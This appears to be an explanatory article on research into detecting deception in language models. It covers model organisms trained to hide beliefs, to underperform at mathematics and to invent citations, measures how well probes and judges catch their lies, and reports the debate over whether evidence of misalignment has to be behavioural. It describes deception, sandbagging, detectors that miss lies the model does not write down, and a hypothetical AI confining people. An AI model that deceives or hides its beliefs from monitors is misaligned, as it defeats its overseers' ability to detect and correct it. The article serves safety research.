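Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore trained 13 new model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. The model organisms covered seven kinds of hidden behaviour, including inventing citations, assuming the user is a woman, and underperforming at mathematics in English. The researchers wrote a system prompt describing each behaviour, collected responses to about 2,000 questions, and had GPT-5.5 correct them slightly. They then trained the model on the responses without the prompt, so that it behaved as if the prompt were still there.

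The researchers verified the beliefs partly by keeping only responses whose chain of thought clearly showed the hidden belief. For instance, a model might write that it knows the user is female and should deny it, and then deny it in its answer. But the training data included such reasoning, so the model could have learned to write it without holding the belief.

The second check used new tasks that didn't ask about the belief but whose answers could depend on it. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French using "contente", not "content". The gender models acted on their assumption in 60% of such cases for one base model and 78% for the other. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. Even a consistent model wouldn't reach 100%, because many of the tasks have good answers that don't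 use the belief. Cooney and colleagues ran this check only on the gender and mathematics models, so the evidence for the other seven is mainly their written reasoning.

They first tested four detectors on 31 ordinary open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that were prompted to lie about facts they knew. All four detectors generally did better on more capable models, with many exceptions. The rank correlation between a detector's accuracy and a general index of capability was between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The probe that relies on the question "Did you lie?" scored 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model, but 0.82 on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters.

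These scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. Most detectors did much worse on the models trained to lie:

| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, GPT-5.5 Pro | chain of thought and answer | about 0.95 | 0.82 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | activations at the reply to that question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
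| Earlier deception probe | activations averaged over the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | probability of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Badly placed thresholds probably explain part of the drop. The earlier deception probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained liars, so it ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, even though it flagged the two at similar rates. The training also mattered. When an unmodified Qwen model was given the gender instructions in a prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, but the earlier probe and the unrelated questions were already at or near chance.

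The judge's lead is partly an artefact of how Cooney and colleagues selected their data, as they acknowledge. They kept only lies that the written reasoning revealed, so their tests can show a probe missing a lie that a reader would catch, but can't measure how often both would miss one.

Cooney and colleagues admit several other gaps. Real lying might arise at any stage of training and leave different internal traces from lying copied from a prompt. The two base models are closely related. The evidence for improvement with capability comes only from prompted lies, and the improvement may not hold for trained ones. Some labels may be wrong because the checks show only that a belief is likely. They also didn't train any model against the detectors. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes but may still be useful as one auditing tool among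 several.

A probe by Hollinsworth and colleagues later reached a median AUROC of 0.94 on the same seven kinds of organism, against 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. For this comparison, their probe used activations that came after the written reasoning. That reasoning stated the hidden goal, so the text may have helped the probe. With the reasoning removed, and at a threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest denials, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies across their eight organisms.

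### Labels that already require a detector

Smith and colleagues argued in 2025 that this kind of test is circular. To evaluate a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. But such a label is a claim about what the model believes and wants, which the detector was supposed to establish.

People can often infer what an animal believes from its behavior because they know what it wants. A hungry dog, for example, looks for food where it believes the food is. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. A chatbot also does little except produce text, and when it contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement reflects its belief. Smith and colleagues think agents may be easier to study because an agent's actions can contradict what it says.

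Researchers can use the chain of thought to label responses as deceptive or honest, since a model that writes "I will mislead the user" is an unusually clear case. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models but object that they count a deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write it down. Suppose a model lies 100 times and its chain of thought reveals 70 of the lies. Under these labels, a detector that recognises only written admissions gets a perfect score despite missing 30 lies, while a detector that catches all 100 appears to raise 30 false alarms. Cooney and colleagues avoided this kind of apparent false alarm by discarding responses with no sign of the belief, but a detector of written admissions would still score perfectly on the remaining responses.

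Smith and colleagues expect this problem to grow as models become more capable, and they think it affects model organisms too. If training makes a model reliably hide a belief, researchers can no longer confirm the belief by asking the model. One option they suggest is to implant beliefs that affect other behaviour, which is how the French translations work.

Cooney and colleagues accept that their approach is circular. Researchers can include a lie only if their own verification method detects it in at least one setting, so they may leave out the hardest cases. Nobody knows whether a lie that one method can detect is also easier for other methods to detect.

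Labels based on correct answers can also be wrong. In one dataset, a model counts as lying if, under pressure, it gives a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, it disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. They suspect that about a third of the original questions have wrong or ambiguous answers.

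A developer who only wants to prevent harm can avoid much of this by labelling what a model does instead of what it believes. For example, the developer can check the record to see whether an agent edited the tests. Cooney and colleagues note that a model could have misaligned goals without being aware enough of them to report them honestly, so developers have to look for the goals directly anyway.

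### Whether the evidence has to be behavioural

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give evidence from inside a model. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that activations alone are unlikely to persuade people to take costly steps, such as withdrawing a model from use. Suppose a well-tested tool reports that an action will have terrible consequences, and not by accident, but people can't see how it would cause them even after an explanation. The essay predicts that the people in charge wouldn't act on the report, and that convincing them would take evidence based at least partly on behavior people can understand.

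Redwood Research still sees uses for evidence from a model's internals. It could lead investigators to an input on which the model does something plainly bad, or support one interpretation of an act already observed. It might also trigger commitments a company has made. But Redwood warns that any model might look misaligned if investigators search hard enough for bad behaviour.

One reader replied that interpretability researchers could take the argument as a challenge to explain their findings better. Another questioned the essay's suggestion that developers could use a robust detector to refine their training, because training against a detector may leave only the misalignment it misses.

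The essay's main claim is about what will persuade people, and a correct finding can fail to do that. Redwood Research concedes that insisting on behavioural evidence also has a drawback. If an action's harm is too subtle for people to understand even with help, a misaligned AI could take that action without leaving evidence that would convince anyone.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper on deception detectors, argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems. Current interpretability tools make errors, and a researcher who finds no sign of deception can't easily rule out having missed it. Nanda used to believe that interpretability could be that reliable, but now recommends combining imperfect methods. He includes interpretability because its errors should differ from those of other methods and because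 it can improve behavioural tests.

Some readers thought this too pessimistic. One suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations covered only tiny parts of models and captured perhaps 20% to 50% of even those. Nanda added that researchers could understand a model by current standards and still miss unwanted behaviour.

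Another reader argued that internal evidence is necessary when a safe model and a dangerous one give the same results on every test developers can run.

Another objection involved a case like the Fanatic, the model trained to justify its hostility. An AI might confine people because it had concluded that this was good for them. Even the best tools would find no malice in its activations, but observers could easily see that it was confining people.
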